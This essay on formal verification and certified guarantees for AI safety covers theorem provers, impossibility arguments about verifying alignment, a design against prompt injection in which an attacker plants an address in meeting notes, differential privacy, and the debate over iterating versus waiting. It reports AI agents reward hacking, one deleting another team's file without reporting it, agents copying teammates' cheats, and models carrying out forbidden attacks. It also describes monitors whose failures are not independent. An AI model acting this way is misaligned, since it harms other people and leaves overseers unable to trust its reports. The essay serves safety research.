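In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro put much of their hope in automated theorem provers. The best system they cited had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a test on Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics. They were right to expect fast progress. In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics, in several cases with proofs that a computer can check.

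They described writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps. Both now take much less work, which should help most where a specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, where the new program has to do what the old one did. Tegmark and Omohundro mention another, the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

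Neural networks benefit less. Robustness verification is NP-complete, so no prover can be fast on every network unless P = NP, and De Palma's networks at 8/255 have little robustness left to prove. The larger opportunity is in networks like De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, which resisted more attacks but had no certificates at that radius. A prover that can find short proofs about such networks might certify whatever part of that resistance is real.

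A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem guarantees the property its readers want. HAWK's security proof was valid, yet it ruled out no forgery at the key sizes the designers proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticize draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts conflict, though somebody still has to decide which draft is right in each case.

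### Do impossibility theorems settle the matter?

Several papers argue that mathematics rules out certified alignment. Most start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo and colleagues explain the idea with a program that defeats any proposed verifier. The program runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so the verifier is wrong whether it answers "aligned" or "misaligned".

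Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on all programs, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be proved safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the theorem that no verifier can certify safe behavior over an unlimited range of inputs. For example, a program that answers every question with "I can't help with that" provably never gives instructions for a weapon. Because the theorem allows such proofs, Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to judge arbitrary systems.

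*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Agarwal claims that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time) at once, and gives two supposedly independent reasons.

The first theorem relies on the known results that exact verification is NP-hard for ordinary ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models belong with ordinary ReLU networks because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. In principle, one could test such a model on every possible input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of only 1,000 bits.

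The second theorem is meant to hold even if P = NP. A tractable verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system could behave perfectly on all of those and badly elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with classifiers that take a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 whenever x is above a threshold θ. A classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that never queries an input in that gap can't distinguish them.

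But a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 and give the right verdict every time, in a single step and without querying the system. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, while the proof assumes the verifier can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a real network the parameters are the weights, which interval bound propagation (IBP) uses directly.

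In the paper's own experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 for every point in a square, then ran IBP on ten nested boxes inside it. IBP certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square. Each contains infinitely many points, so by the logic of the second theorem, no finite calculation should have been able to certify it. IBP failed to certify the boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the theorem predicts, but loose intervals are a simpler explanation. The trained network may also have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in these larger boxes, in which case IBP should not have certified them.

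Agarwal's conclusion still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, because it follows from the first theorem alone. The second, independent barrier fails, at least for anyone who has the weights. The argument about queries is sound for a customer who can reach a model only through the internet, as is the case for most outside testers.

### Guarantees outside the model's judgment

Melo and colleagues describe a simple way to get a guarantee for any model that always finishes its computation. A separate program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the model does. Defining the judge is difficult, which is the specification problem again. Agents pose a further difficulty because they act in a loop, and a judge that approves every single step may miss the combined effect of those steps.

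The method works well when the judge can apply a rule without understanding the text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues including Carlini and Tramèr, uses it to protect agents that read email and documents, where attackers can hide instructions. One language model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. Another extracts details from the documents but cannot act. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a fixed policy before every action.

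Suppose a user asks the agent to send a file to the colleague named in some meeting notes, and an attacker has put a different address in the notes. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document and checks whether the address's owner may see the file. The owner may not, so the interpreter blocks the message, even if the attacker's text has manipulated the output of both language models. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which is a small loss by the standards of certified image classifiers. The guarantee covers only where data may go, so the policy would not stop the attacker's text from making the agent write a misleading summary.

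Differential privacy, from which Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues borrowed the first smoothing certificates, gives a guarantee about training. Let D and D′ be any two training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. A training method is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

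With small ε and δ, nobody can learn much from the finished model about whether a particular record was in the training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the standard method, in which the trainer limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds Gaussian noise to each update.

Of the guarantees for neural networks discussed so far, differential privacy most resembles a security proof in cryptography. The designer proves it once, for the training procedure, and it holds for every dataset and every network that the procedure produces. It needs no hardness assumption and holds even if an attacker can see all the weights. However, private training reduces a model's abilities. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and described its abilities as comparable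 to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. Leaving δ aside, ε = 2 means that one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The guarantee is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences, and even perfect privacy would not prevent a model from lying.

In both cases the property concerns data and permissions, which people can define exactly, and the proof does not depend on what the network has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a proof about a whole self-driving car can use a formal definition of a collision, even though nobody can formally define a correctly recognized pedestrian. Such a proof still needs an assumption about how often the recognition system fails, and that number comes from tests. The enforcement can also fail. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical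 weaknesses in the hardware, much as side channels bypass a valid security proof.

### What present assurance rests on

Developers have measurements of how AI agents behave in general. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while violating its purpose. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 0.8%, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the cases, in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

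A rate of 0.8% is about 2⁻⁷, well below the 2⁻¹ for machine learning in Carlini's table, though these agents faced no attacker. The 0.8% is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If an agent's true rate is 0.8% and runs are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs with no failures.

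Those runs would also have to resemble actual use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes its tests and then meets drivers who have learned to behave more aggressively around such cars. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments measuring how strongly the setting affects cheating by AI agents, using 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% for the others.

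These results also undermine a common way of combining weak safeguards to get strong assurance. If two independent monitors each miss 1% of failures, together they miss only 0.01%. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this calculation as a standard tool of safety engineering. It does not hold for agents that copy one another, because their failures are not independent. Vaid's rates show how far a group can depart from what tests of single agents would predict.

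Counting the failures is itself difficult. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on people or language models to recognize cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, which makes the count reliable for those loopholes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models may find cheats nobody foresaw or do more to hide them. All five models it checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Newer models don't always break rules less often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, carried out forbidden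 attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. No real system was at risk in that test, but AISI also lists recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets outside the limits of an evaluation.

Failure rates also differ when people are trying to cause failures. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Skill or persistence evidently matters a great deal, so an average over all participants understates what the best attackers can do.

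### Test and repair, or get it right first?

Both sides of a long dispute about AI development can cite the absence of proofs to support their position. One side, which includes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, favors releasing systems gradually and learning from what goes wrong. His *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) recommends a tight loop of learning and careful iteration while the stakes are still fairly low. On this view, missing proofs are normal, because aircraft and medicines became safe through testing, accidents and repair, and an industry that waited for a proof would learn nothing in the meantime.

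Bridges are a good example of learning from failure, though Dalrymple and colleagues use them to argue for better theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers gained part of that understanding by studying the wreckage, which they could do because each collapse was a local disaster.

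The record of adversarial examples is less encouraging for those who would rely on trial and error. Conditions were about as favorable as they get, since researchers could test a defense within hours and nobody was hurt when it failed. Yet for years they published defenses that known techniques could break. Iteration made adversarial training much stronger, but it has not produced a classifier that reliably withstands small changes to its input.

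The other side holds that some failures would leave nobody able to make repairs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a serious mistake at that point would kill everyone. Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar worry, and they conclude that anyone who wants to be certain a system never escapes or invents a biological weapon must impose that requirement and never run a version without a proof that it meets it. If proofs are far off, following this rule means a long wait, and critics can fairly answer that for a requirement as vague as "good behavior" the wait might never end.

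The missing proofs alone do not justify either iterating or waiting. The case for iteration also depends on failures being visible and repairable, and the case for waiting depends on at least one failure being hidden or irreparable. Evidence about today's systems mostly supports iteration. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as harmless or easily recoverable and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the reports. They also come from people who noticed the problem and could still switch the agent off, so they provide little evidence about a system that could hide its failures or prevent its users from correcting them.

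Dalrymple and colleagues take a position between the two. They want developers to use tests now and work on proofs in parallel, with monitors that check whether the world model still fits and a backup system that takes over if it does not. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to justify high confidence that the system is safe. This would need a bound on the rate of serious failures, with its assumptions stated, which 25 test scenarios cannot provide. Below that level, the developer would track a cheating rate of 0.8% and try to reduce it.
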